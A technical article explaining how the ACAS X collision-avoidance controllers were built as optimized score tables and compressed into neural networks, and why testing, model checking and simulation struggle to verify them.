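# Formal Verification of Table-Based and Machine-Learned Controllers in Safety-Critical Systems

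## How a collision-avoidance controller became a table and then a network

A controller is the part of a machine that decides what it should do next. In most safety-critical systems, people write the controller as rules, and other people read the rules, test them and, for the most critical parts, prove theorems about them. This last step, formal verification, is a mathematical proof, usually made with the help of software, that a system satisfies a precise statement in every case the statement covers.

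Some newer controllers contain no such rules. An optimization program computes the controller and stores it as millions of numbers, or a training procedure fits a neural network. Nobody can tell from the numbers why the controller acts as it does. Researchers have done extensive verification research on one example, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), a family of aircraft systems from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

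A collision-avoidance system is a last safeguard when airspace rules, air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout have all failed to keep aircraft apart. It is installed on one aircraft, the ownship, and tracks another, the intruder. When the two get too close, it issues an advisory to the pilot, such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min", and otherwise it outputs "clear of conflict". Its purpose is to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), defined as two aircraft coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other.

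### TCAS II and the geometry of flight paths

The older system on airliners, TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), was developed in response to a series of accidents. A collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 killed 128 people and led to the founding of the FAA. Airliner collisions over San Diego in 1978 (144 deaths) and Cerritos, California, in 1986 (82 deaths) convinced Congress that aircraft needed protection on board, independent of controllers on the ground. By 2007, more than 25,000 aircraft carried TCAS, according to *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), an article in the journal of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop the system.

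*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how TCAS picks an advisory. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines, estimates the time to closest approach and the miss distance, and alerts if both are small. It then models a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a 5-second delay for the pilot to react, followed by a 0.25 g acceleration. It chooses the direction that gives more separation, then the lowest vertical rate in that direction that gives enough. Engineers added many heuristic rules and parameter settings to this core logic to handle sensor noise, slow pilots and several intruders at once, and to decide when to strengthen or reverse an advisory.

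The logic is weak because it relies on one assumed future. On 1 July 2002, two TCAS-equipped aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the crew advised to climb followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Reversing the other aircraft's advisory to a climb would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. Engineers later patched this particular case. TCAS also produces many unnecessary alerts. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in some situations, more than 80% of its alerts come during normal procedures with no collision risk. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) points out that the logic is also difficult to modify and does not easily accept new kinds of sensor.

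### ACAS X as an optimization problem

The alternative goes back at least to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, a January 2010 report to the FAA by Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues. Engineers write a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots move and assign a penalty to each kind of bad outcome, rather than writing the decision rules. A computer then works out the best advisory for every situation in the model.

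The ACAS X family includes ACAS Xa, which gives vertical advisories to crewed commercial aircraft, and ACAS Xu, which serves large unmanned aircraft. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a Massachusetts computing center, also lists sXu for small unmanned aircraft and Xr for helicopters and urban air mobility.

The mathematical form is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has four parts:

- a set of states $S$, each of which describes an encounter at one moment (relative altitude, speeds, time left);
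- a set of actions $A$, here the advisories;
- a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, strongly negative for an NMAC and mildly negative for disturbing the pilot;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that the next state is $s'$.

In a Markov model, the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the aircraft got there. The state therefore has to include the previous advisory, because otherwise the model could not apply an extra penalty for reversing it.

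Solving the MDP means finding a score $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action: the total reward to expect from taking $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The program starts with all scores at zero and applies the Bellman update until they settle:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s' \in S} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a' \in A} Q(s',a')$$

The number $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes the sums converge. The controller then follows the best-score rule,

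$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A} Q(s,a),$$

which reads: in state $s$, issue the advisory with the highest score. (Some papers speak of costs, where lower is better. The difference is one of sign.)

In a small example with invented numbers, the altitude difference is divided into bands. At the final second, an aircraft in the intruder's band scores −100 and an aircraft in any other band scores 0. One second earlier, an aircraft in the intruder's band with no advisory stays there with probability 0.5 and otherwise drifts out, so "clear of conflict" scores 0.5 × (−100) = −50. A climb advisory carries a penalty of 1 but cuts the probability of staying to 0.25, so it scores −1 + 0.25 × (−100) = −26. Climbing scores higher, so the program uses −26 as the value of that state when it moves back another second and repeats the calculation.

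This backward computation, called dynamic programming, accounts for every possible trajectory without listing them. The collision-avoidance MDP has more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe, yet Kochenderfer and colleagues completed the computation for the early ACAS X in about 10 minutes on one thread of a desktop computer.

Some of the resulting behavior surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When the two aircraft are almost level with each other, the optimized logic sometimes delays its advisory. Noise in the flight paths will probably carry the ownship a little above or below the intruder, and an advisory issued a few seconds later is less likely to need reversing. In other states, the best advisory is to climb even though the ownship is below the intruder, because the ownship is already climbing and has no time to pass underneath. Both behaviors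 follow from the model's probabilities and penalties rather than from rules that someone wrote.

In simulation, an early version of ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. But it issued 38% more advisories on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, because the designers had not modeled such approaches. The table is optimal only for the model used to produce it, and any proof of its safety will also depend on modeling assumptions.

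### From stored scores to an advisory in flight

Altitude and speed vary continuously, but a computer can store only finitely many scores, so engineers choose a list of values for each variable. Every combination of these values is a cutpoint, and the score table holds one score per advisory at every cutpoint. The values can be unevenly spaced. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) analyzes a version of ACAS Xa called run 13. Its altitude differences are 50 ft apart between −400 ft and 400 ft, where a mistake matters most, and the steps then widen until the last one covers 4,000 ft.

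A real encounter almost never falls on a cutpoint. ACAS Xa deals with this by multilinear interpolation. The state lies inside a cell of the grid, a box in as many dimensions as there are variables, and the score of each advisory is a weighted average over the corners $v$ of that box:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{v} w_v(s)\, Q(v,a)$$

The weights add up to 1, and each corner's weight grows as the state approaches that corner. With a single variable, this is ordinary linear interpolation. If the state is a quarter of the way from one cutpoint to the next, the first cutpoint has weight 0.75 and the second has weight 0.25.

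The software averages the scores at neighboring cutpoints before it picks the best advisory, so it can pick one that is best at neither cutpoint. Suppose that "climb" scores 10 at the left cutpoint and 0 at the right, "clear of conflict" scores 0 at the left and 10 at the right, and "do not descend" scores 8 at both. Halfway between them, the scores are 5, 5 and 8, so "do not descend" has the highest score. Checking every cutpoint can therefore miss an advisory that the system gives. Jeannin and colleagues illustrate the same effect in two dimensions.

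The horizontal table of ACAS Xu uses nearest-neighbor lookup, a cruder method in which the system takes the scores of the closest cutpoint. Advisories are therefore constant over small blocks of the state space and change abruptly at the borders.

Three further steps may come between the table and the pilot.

Sensors are noisy, so ACAS Xu's tracking software supplies a few possible states $s^{(i)}$ with weights $b(s^{(i)})$, and the system chooses the action $a$ that maximizes the weighted sum $\sum_i b(s^{(i)})\, Q(s^{(i)},a)$.

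When there are several intruders, the system looks up the scores for each one and either adds them or uses those of the worst-case intruder. Both methods need the scores for all the actions, not just which action scored best. This later ruled out the simplest way of compressing the table, which was to store only the best action.

Finally, the system adds corrections in flight, called online scores, for factors outside the MDP, such as closeness to the ground or coordination with another equipped aircraft. Most verification work omits these corrections, so a result about the table may not hold for the system on board.

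### Why the table outgrew its hardware

A grid with $k$ values for each of $n$ variables has $k^n$ points, so the table grows exponentially with the number of variables. Adding a variable with ten values makes the table ten times larger. Vertical logic can represent the horizontal geometry with a single number, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Horizontal logic needs distance, two angles and two speeds, as well as the time until vertical separation is lost. These extra variables are the main reason the ACAS Xu table is so much bigger than early ACAS Xa tables.

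Published sizes differ widely because they describe different versions. The ACAS Xu figures below come from *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018).

| Version | Source | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Early ACAS X, vertical | Kochenderfer and colleagues | Up to 10 million states; about 300 MB |
| ACAS Xa, run 13 | Jeannin and colleagues | Two sub-tables, with 698,819 and 38,053,125 points |
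| ACAS Xu horizontal, as computed | Julian and colleagues | Hundreds of gigabytes |
| ACAS Xu horizontal, downsampled 180-fold | Julian and colleagues | 120 million states, 600 million scores; over 2 GB |

The paper behind the run 13 entry also gives a far larger number of cutpoints, 648,591,384,375. The two sub-tables work in succession, and the larger number counts the combinations. The smaller sub-table has exactly as many points as the horizontal grid (187 angles × 37 speeds × 101 distances). The larger sub-table has 41 times as many points as the rest of the grid, which would fit a sub-table that takes a time to conflict as one of its inputs. Splitting the table this way keeps storage modest, but an exhaustive check would still have to cover all 649 billion combinations.

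Downsampling (last row) discards cutpoints after the optimization, mainly where neighboring scores vary smoothly. The resulting 2 GB table was still too large. Certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted logic that would run on existing units. There is no formal limit, but Julian and colleagues judged that anything under 120 MB would be small enough. Memory is still a problem. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, puts the memory needed to embed the system at 4 GiB or more. The study's example of current hardware, the latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace, has 512 MB.

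### Compression into ReLU networks

Engineers first tried ordinary compression. Merging blocks of identical scores and storing each number at half precision was enough for an early ACAS Xa table, but not for the ACAS Xu table. In 2016, *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, compared two stronger methods. One, origami compression, folds the table along its symmetries (a left turn mirrors a right turn) and merges sub-tables that are nearly identical. Its most accurate setting took 812.6 MB and changed the best advisory in 0.34% of states, while its smallest took 172.7 MB and changed the best advisory in 11.61%.

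The other method replaced the table with a neural network, a formula with adjustable numbers that takes the state variables in and puts one score per advisory out. The formula alternates two operations. Let $x_0$ be the input. Each hidden layer computes

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{relu}(W_i x_i + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{relu}(x) = \max(0,x),$$

and the output is $W_L x_L + b_L$, with no max at the end. The matrices $W_i$ and vectors $b_i$ are the adjustable numbers, or parameters. ReLU stands for rectified linear unit. Since $\max(0,x)$ consists of two straight pieces, the whole network is piecewise linear: the input space falls into many regions, and within each the scores are a linear function of the input. Several of the exact verification methods depend on this fact.

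Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of error over the table's entries. Squared error, the usual choice, works badly here because the best and second-best advisories have almost equal scores in many states, so a tiny error can swap them. A network trained with squared error reproduced the table's turn advisories in only 72–74% of the states that had them. Training on the best advisory alone would get that advisory right, but it would discard the scores that the system needs for uncertain states and multiple intruders.

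The remedy was an asymmetric loss, which penalizes an error more heavily if it pushes toward a wrong choice. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a version in full. Write $e$ for the network's score minus the table's score, and $N$ for the number of advisories:

| | Network's score too low ($e < 0$) | Network's score too high or exact ($e \ge 0$) |
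|---|---|---|
| Best advisory | $c\,(N-1)\,(e^2 + \lvert e \rvert)$ | $e^2$ |
| Any other advisory | $e^2$ | $c\,(e^2 + \lvert e \rvert)$ |

They set $c = 40$. With nine advisories, undervaluing the best one by 0.5 gives a loss of 320 × 0.75 = 240, while overvaluing it by the same amount gives 0.25. The factor $N-1$ compensates for there being $N-1$ other advisories for each best one. The term $\lvert e \rvert$ keeps the gradient from vanishing as errors become small. With a simpler form of this loss, the 2016 work preserved 90–94% of turn advisories, up from 72–74%.

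That first network replaced the table's 600 million scores with about 600,000 parameters and took up 2.4 MB. Its best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of the 120 million states, or about 2.5 million states. Julian and colleagues also tried decision trees in the 2018 paper, but these got the advisory wrong in more than 6% of states, even at sizes up to 100 MB.

Surprisingly, the network did better in simulation than the table it had copied. Over 1.5 million encounters, the probability of an NMAC was 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ with the table and 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ with the network, which also produced fewer alerts and reversals. In one encounter, the network called for a left turn slightly earlier than the table did. The aircraft under network control passed in front of the intruder, while the one under table control changed direction too late and suffered an NMAC. Julian and colleagues attribute the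 gain to the network's smoothness, since its output has no blocks or jumps between cutpoints. They also caution that the encounters over-represented near misses, so the drop in alerts might not hold in ordinary traffic. Agreement with the table is a separate question from safety, and simulation cannot settle either for states it did not cover.

The network was slower than the table. One pass took 0.32 ms, about 100 times as long as a table lookup, though optimized matrix routines cut this to 0.077 ms. The 2018 paper removed this disadvantage by splitting the table and training a separate, smaller network for each part. The previous advisory is a natural variable to split on because it takes only a few values and is always available to the system, so the software can select the right network and run only that one.

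### VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

ACAS X was hard for outsiders to study because parts of it were still in development and not public. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore released two simplified systems with their code, VerticalCAS (based on early versions of ACAS Xa) and HorizontalCAS (based on early versions of ACAS Xu). Other papers call them VCAS and HCAS. Each includes a table and networks, and much of the later research uses them.

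| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Relative altitude, ±8,000 ft (65 values); vertical rate of ownship and of intruder, ±6,000 ft/min (39 values each) | Range, 0–50,000 ft (32); bearing of the intruder (41); relative heading (41); speeds fixed at 200 ft/s for ownship and 185 ft/s for intruder |
| Countdown τ | Time to loss of horizontal separation, 0–40 s (41) | Time to loss of vertical separation, 0–80 s (81) |
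| Previous advisory | 9 values | 5 values |
| States | About 36.5 million | About 21.8 million |
| Networks | 9, one per previous advisory | 40, one per pair of previous advisory and τ |
| Storage, table to networks | 1.22 GB to 103 KB | 40.6 MB to 442 KB |
| Same advisory as the table | 94.9% | 97.9% |

VerticalCAS works in steps of one second. Its advisories are "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend", and climbs and descents of at least 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min, some of them reserved for strengthening an earlier advisory. Each allows a range of accelerations: a first climb advisory, for instance, has the ownship accelerate upward at between 8.33 and 16.2 ft/s² until it reaches the target rate. The intruder may accelerate at up to g/8 in either direction. If $h$ is the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, then one second later it is

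$$h' = h + \dot h_{\text{int}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ddot h_{\text{int}} - \dot h_{\text{own}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\ddot h_{\text{own}},$$

where one dot stands for vertical rate and two for vertical acceleration. For the transition probabilities each aircraft takes its middle acceleration with probability 0.5 and each extreme with probability 0.25, so every state and advisory has nine possible successors. The rewards penalize NMACs, alerts, reversals, changes of strength, and advisories that take the ownship through the intruder's altitude.

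HorizontalCAS uses the same five advisories as ACAS Xu: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Weak turns are 1 to 2 degrees per second, and strong turns are 2 to 4. HorizontalCAS has networks for only eight values of τ (0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 seconds), so the software rounds τ down to the nearest of these.

All the networks are small, with three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 units. The VerticalCAS networks are about 12,000 times smaller than the 1.22 GB table, but much of that difference arises because the table includes the intruder's vertical rate, at 39 values. The networks leave it out because the safety analysis covered only intruders in level flight. A table for level intruders alone would take about 32 MB, around 300 times the size of the networks. The HorizontalCAS figures are closer to a fair comparison, because 40.6 MB is roughly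 the size of the scores for eight values of τ. The ratio there is a little over 90.

Even with these agreement figures, the network can make many errors. On the grid for level intruders, which has 935,415 states, a 5.1% disagreement is about 48,000 states. The percentage alone is not enough to determine where those states are or whether the errors are harmful. One later design stores the correct answers for such states in a small table beside the network.

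Results on these two systems do not carry over directly to certified ACAS X. Christensen and colleagues compared them with the published standards, which cover speeds from 0 to 600 knots, whereas HorizontalCAS fixes the speeds of both aircraft. At similar grid spacing, they estimate that a subsystem of full ACAS Xu has 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for a subsystem of HorizontalCAS. For ACAS Xa, they estimate 130 million, compared with about 4 million for its simplified counterpart. They also found small differences between the released code and the 2019 paper. In the code, both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s and the range extends to 56,000 ft.

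### The vocabulary of verification

A property is a precise statement to prove about a controller, usually of the form "for all inputs in this region, the output satisfies this condition". For example, researchers checked whether early ACAS Xu networks advise a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. A counterexample is a concrete input, or a whole encounter, that violates the property, and one is enough to refute it.

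A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a property holds. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier may stop without an answer, which is inconvenient but not misleading, whereas an unsound one can certify a dangerous controller.

Open-loop verification checks which advisory the controller alone gives for each input. Closed-loop verification also includes the motion of the aircraft. Each advisory changes the flight path, the new positions become the next input, and the analysis checks whether any such sequence ends in an NMAC. Julian and Kochenderfer call the open-loop properties sanity checks, which ought to hold but do not guarantee safety over time. For example, a controller might give a defensible advisory every second,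 first to climb and then to descend, yet keep the ownship level with the intruder until they collide. Bak and Tran (2022) observe in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* that most work on the ACAS Xu networks has nonetheless been open-loop.

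## Why testing and ordinary model checking fall short

Engineers test aircraft software heavily and have ways to measure whether they have tested enough. Those measures suit programs whose decisions are written in the code, but in a table-based or learned controller the code is short and the decisions come from stored numbers.

### Code coverage when the decisions are data

The usual measure is structural coverage, the share of a program's structure that a set of tests exercises. Statement coverage counts the lines that run at least once, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each if-then choice. Aviation guidance for the most critical software uses a stricter form, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with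 the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", for which four tests are enough:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition and produce opposite decisions. The same is true of tests 3 and 4 for the second condition, and of tests 1 and 4 for the third. Showing that each condition can change the decision is informative for ordinary code, because a programmer put each condition there for a reason.

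The code that reads a score table only does a few steps of lookup and interpolation, so perhaps thirty well-chosen tests would exercise every line and condition. But according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021), the core ACAS X table has 29,212,664 interpolation regions and at least half a trillion cases to consider. Thirty tests would touch about a millionth of those regions. If someone swapped the scores for "climb" and "descend" in an untested region, code coverage would still be 100%. Jeannin and colleagues call tests of this kind, such as one test per path through the program, "hopelessly insufficient" for ACAS X.

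The code of a neural network is even simpler, a loop of multiplications and additions that runs the same way for every input. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) points out that if the units use a smooth function such as the arctangent, the code has no branches and a single test achieves full MC/DC. A ReLU unit does branch, because max(0, x) depends on whether x is positive, and the number of possible branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) therefore describes full coverage as either trivial or intractable.

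Researchers have tried to define coverage on the network's units instead. The simplest version, neuron coverage, requires each unit to be active in at least one test, and a few inputs from the training data can bring it to 100%. Sun and colleagues proposed stricter criteria modelled on MC/DC. One of them requires a pair of inputs between which exactly one unit in a layer switches on or off and a chosen unit in the next layer switches too. In their small example network, the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) are such a pair. The first unit's value goes from 0.4 to −1, the other two units in its layer keep their signs, and a unit in the next layer goes from 0.8 to −14.

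Such tests do find bugs, but it is hard to say what full coverage would mean. In MC/DC, a condition such as "c ≠ 4" stands for something in the design, whereas a unit in a trained network has no assigned meaning. Ashmore and Banks (2021) conclude in *Utility of Neural Network Coverage Measures* that the current measures cannot give the confidence that requirements-based coverage gives for traditional software. They see other uses for the measures, such as choosing between two networks of similar performance or monitoring a network in operation.

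### What happens between cutpoints

A more ambitious tester might check the table at every cutpoint, but would still miss advisories that win only through interpolation, like "do not descend" in the earlier example. Such an advisory can occupy most of a cell. Call the three advisories in that example A ("climb", scoring 10 at the left cutpoint and 0 at the right), B ("do not descend", 8 at both) and C ("clear of conflict", 0 and 10). At a fraction $t$ of the way across, their scores are

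$$Q_A = 10(1-t), \qquad Q_B = 8, \qquad Q_C = 10t.$$

B scores higher than A when $10(1-t) < 8$, which means $t > 0.2$, and higher than C when $10t < 8$, which means $t < 0.8$. So the system issues B between 20% and 80% of the way across the cell. If B scored 6 at both ends, it would still be best in the middle fifth. If it scored below 5 at both ends, it would never be best.

If the same advisory is best at every corner of a cell, it is best throughout the cell, because a weighted average preserves the order. Only cells where different advisories are best at different corners are difficult to check. In five dimensions, a cell has 32 corners and each corner's weight is a product of five factors, so the borders between advisories are curved surfaces rather than points on a line.

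### Why 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns

A ReLU network is piecewise linear because each of its units, for a given input, is either on, passing its value along unchanged, or off, passing along zero. Each on-off pattern reduces the network to a single linear formula, so a verifier could in principle check these formulas one at a time.

The number of patterns is the problem, because each unit has two states and every added unit doubles the count. A network with 300 units allows up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Even a VerticalCAS network, with five layers of 25 units, allows up to $2^{125}$, or about $4 \times 10^{37}$.

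Some on/off patterns may be impossible. For example, if two units compute $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, the second is on only when $x$ exceeds 1, and then the first is on as well, so only three of the four patterns can occur. The reduction can be large when a network has few inputs. The first layer of a VerticalCAS network divides a three-dimensional input space with 25 planes, which can produce at most 2,626 regions, compared with $2^{25}$ (over 33 million) combinations of units being on or off. Later layers divide those regions further, though, and finding out which patterns can occur takes additional computation. The general problem of checking a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

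### Enumerating encounters

Model checking is the standard way to go beyond individual tests. A program takes a finite model of a system, visits every state the system can reach, and reports any that violate a specified property. It has worked well for computer hardware, which has a finite number of states.

Aircraft positions and speeds vary continuously, so the number of possible test cases is infinite. Ghorbal, Jeannin and colleagues point out in *Hybrid Theorem Proving of Aerospace Systems* that even seven variables with only 1,000 possible values each would need $10^{21}$ test cases. At a billion tests a second, that would take more than 30,000 years.

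The number of cases also grows with the length of the encounter. In VerticalCAS, every state and advisory has nine possible successors a second later, so a 40-second encounter can unfold in $9^{40}$ ways, about $1.5 \times 10^{38}$. On a grid, many of these paths pass through the same cutpoint, and a model checker can treat them together from there on. Real flight paths generally don't meet at grid points, so to get a finite model the analyst has to round every new position to the grid, and the result then holds only for the rounded motion. Jeannin and colleagues were able to check all 649 billion cutpoints of ACAS Xa run 13 only because a separately proved formula covered the continuous motion after each one.

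### No requirement for a single number

Even with unlimited computing power, a tester would still need to know which outputs are correct. In conventional aviation software, engineers trace each piece of code and each test back to a written requirement, as the certification standards expect. A score of −26 for "climb" in one cell of a table has no such requirement. It results from the model's probabilities and penalties, and nobody chose −26 over −27. A network's weights can't be traced to requirements either. Developers can study what a unit responds to after training, but they cannot impose a meaning on it beforehand.

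The table is not a ready-made specification for the network trained on it, because the table also needs a specification to be checked against. Where the two disagree, the network is not necessarily wrong. In simulations, the first ACAS Xu network had fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the table it imitated.

No controller can meet the obvious system-level requirement that the aircraft never come too close. For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, straight toward each other. The ownship's pilot takes 5 seconds to respond to "climb at 1,500 ft/min" and then accelerates upward at a quarter of g. The aircraft needs 3.1 seconds to reach the target rate, gaining 39 ft, and another 2.4 seconds to gain the rest of the required 100 ft of vertical separation. The advisory therefore comes too late if the aircraft will be within 500 ft horizontally in less than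 about 10.5 seconds. Cleaveland and colleagues note that an intruder can also defeat any strategy if it can maneuver more sharply than the ownship. Sensor noise and the need to keep alerts rare leave further risk.

A usable property therefore needs conditions. It might cover only certain starting states, limit the intruder's acceleration, and assume that the pilot complies within a certain time. Someone has to choose these conditions, and a proof is worth little if they are unrealistic.

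Optimizing the table does not guarantee a safety property. The optimization minimizes the expected penalty, so it can accept a bad outcome that is sufficiently unlikely. Suppose the penalty is 100 for an NMAC and 1 for an alert, and staying silent leads to an NMAC only if the intruder suddenly climbs, which the model considers 0.5% likely. The expected penalty for silence is then 0.5. An alert that removes the danger completely has a penalty of 1, so the optimal controller stays silent. An analysis that allows any intruder motion will correctly report this state as a failure, even though the table is optimal for its model. Whether to change the table depends on how much one trusts the 0.5% estimate.

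### Simulation with encounter models

Developers could not enumerate all encounters or rule out every near mid-air collision (NMAC), so they relied mainly on statistics. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach, which is based on an encounter model, a probabilistic description of how aircraft behave when they are close to each other. The models behind the ACAS X work used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States.

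Analysts first search the tracks for encounters and extract variables such as altitude, speed and turn rate. They then fit two Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another, with a probability distribution attached to each variable. Drawing altitude and speed separately, for instance, would miss that aircraft tend to fly faster at high altitude. One network generates the starting situation, and the other generates each time step from the one before. The model draws both flight paths jointly for aircraft under air traffic control, because a controller's instructions affect both, and independently for aircraft flying visually without such control.

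The simulator then runs the avoidance system in many generated encounters and counts the NMACs, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. If the true probability of an NMAC is $p$ and there are $n$ runs, the relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. With $p = 10^{-9}$, a billion runs yield one NMAC on average, and reducing the error to 10% takes a hundred billion runs. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed. The simulator draws encounters from a distribution $q(x)$ that favors dangerous ones, rather than from the realistic distribution $p(x)$, and weights each NMAC by $p(x)/q(x)$ to correct for the bias. Choosing a good $q(x)$ is difficult, so the cross-entropy method adapts it over several rounds.

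Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce results that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory obtained for a late development version of ACAS Xa:

| Encounter set | Encounters | NMAC probability, TCAS | NMAC probability, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.179 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ | about 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.361 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.627 × 10⁻⁴ | about 17% |
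| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.106 × 10⁻² | 1.873 × 10⁻² | about 54% |

On a separate set of encounters, ACAS Xa also issued 52% fewer alerts. ACAS Xa does better than TCAS in every comparison, which is good evidence that it is safer on average. But the size of the benefit varies threefold, and the probability itself varies about a hundredfold, depending on which encounters the simulator draws. New kinds of aircraft have little radar history, so modelers have to rely partly on expert judgment for them.

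The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major developmental flight-test campaigns. These tests helped correct the simulator and exposed several performance problems, but they were far too few to measure the rate of a rare event such as a collision. Ordinary operation provides hardly any data either, because jet airliners now collide about once in 650 million flight hours. Katz and colleagues state that simulation gives no guarantee, because it does not cover every possible scenario.

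### Adaptive stress testing

Random simulation spends nearly all its time on encounters that end safely. Adaptive stress testing searches directly for the most likely failure. Likelihood matters because a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is almost always possible if the other pilot behaves strangely enough.

Lee and colleagues treat everything random in the simulator as a sequence of disturbances $x_0, x_1, \ldots$, such as the small changes of course and climb rate that pilots make. The search tries to solve

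$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E,$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at step $t$ and $E$ is the set of NMAC states. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances and receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ as its reward at each step. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a high total means a likely path. At the end it receives a fixed bonus if there was an NMAC, and otherwise a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The penalty gives the search a direction to follow before it has found any failure.

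The researchers had ACAS Xa only as a compiled program and could not see its internal state, so they had the search choose random seeds, the numbers that start a random-number generator. Because the same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, the search could return to an earlier moment by replaying the seeds up to that point. The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, keeps a tree of the choices tried so far, revisits promising branches more often, and completes each run with random choices.

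The main test used run 13 of ACAS Xa, the version whose table Jeannin and colleagues analyzed. All aircraft carried the system, the sensors had no noise, and the pilots followed every advisory exactly, after 5 seconds for the first and 3 seconds for later ones. The search found an NMAC in 18 of 100 two-aircraft starting situations and 25 of 100 three-aircraft ones. With the same computing time, plain Monte Carlo simulation found none in two-aircraft encounters.

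These rates are not collision risks, because the search started from situations already likely to lead to trouble and steered the aircraft toward each other. The search is useful for the individual cases it found. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's response delay, so the ownship began to climb from below the intruder. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated toward one it was about to pass. Alerting earlier could guard against that, but it would also produce many more alerts in harmless encounters. The three-aircraft search also found a weakness in coordination. Aircraft exchange messages in pairs about which should climb and which should descend, and in rare cases all three received contradictory messages and none gained vertical separation. The ACAS X developers knew of the problem and were working on it.

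Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. Across 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had an NMAC and 39 on which only TCAS did. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but sometimes causes it to fail in encounters with high vertical speeds.

An NMAC found this way is a real counterexample for the simulated system, and anyone can replay it. But in the 82 two-aircraft cases where the search found none, either no NMAC was reachable or the search missed it, and there is no way to determine which from the search results.

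### Probabilistic model checking of ACAS X

Ordinary model checking determines only whether an event can happen, which is unhelpful for near mid-air collisions (NMACs) because the answer is yes. Probabilistic model checking computes how likely the event is from every state of a finite model. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) applied it to an early, published version of the ACAS X logic because they did not have access to the current one.

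The model starts 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. It tracks the altitude difference (up to 1,000 ft either way), the two vertical rates (up to 2,500 ft/min), the previous advisory and whether the pilot is following it. A pilot who has received a new climb or descend advisory has a 1/6 probability of starting to follow it each second. With 21 values for each of the three continuous variables and 13 combinations of advisory and pilot behavior, the model has 40 × 21³ × 13 = 4,815,720 states. With 101 values for each continuous variable, it has 535,756,520 states.

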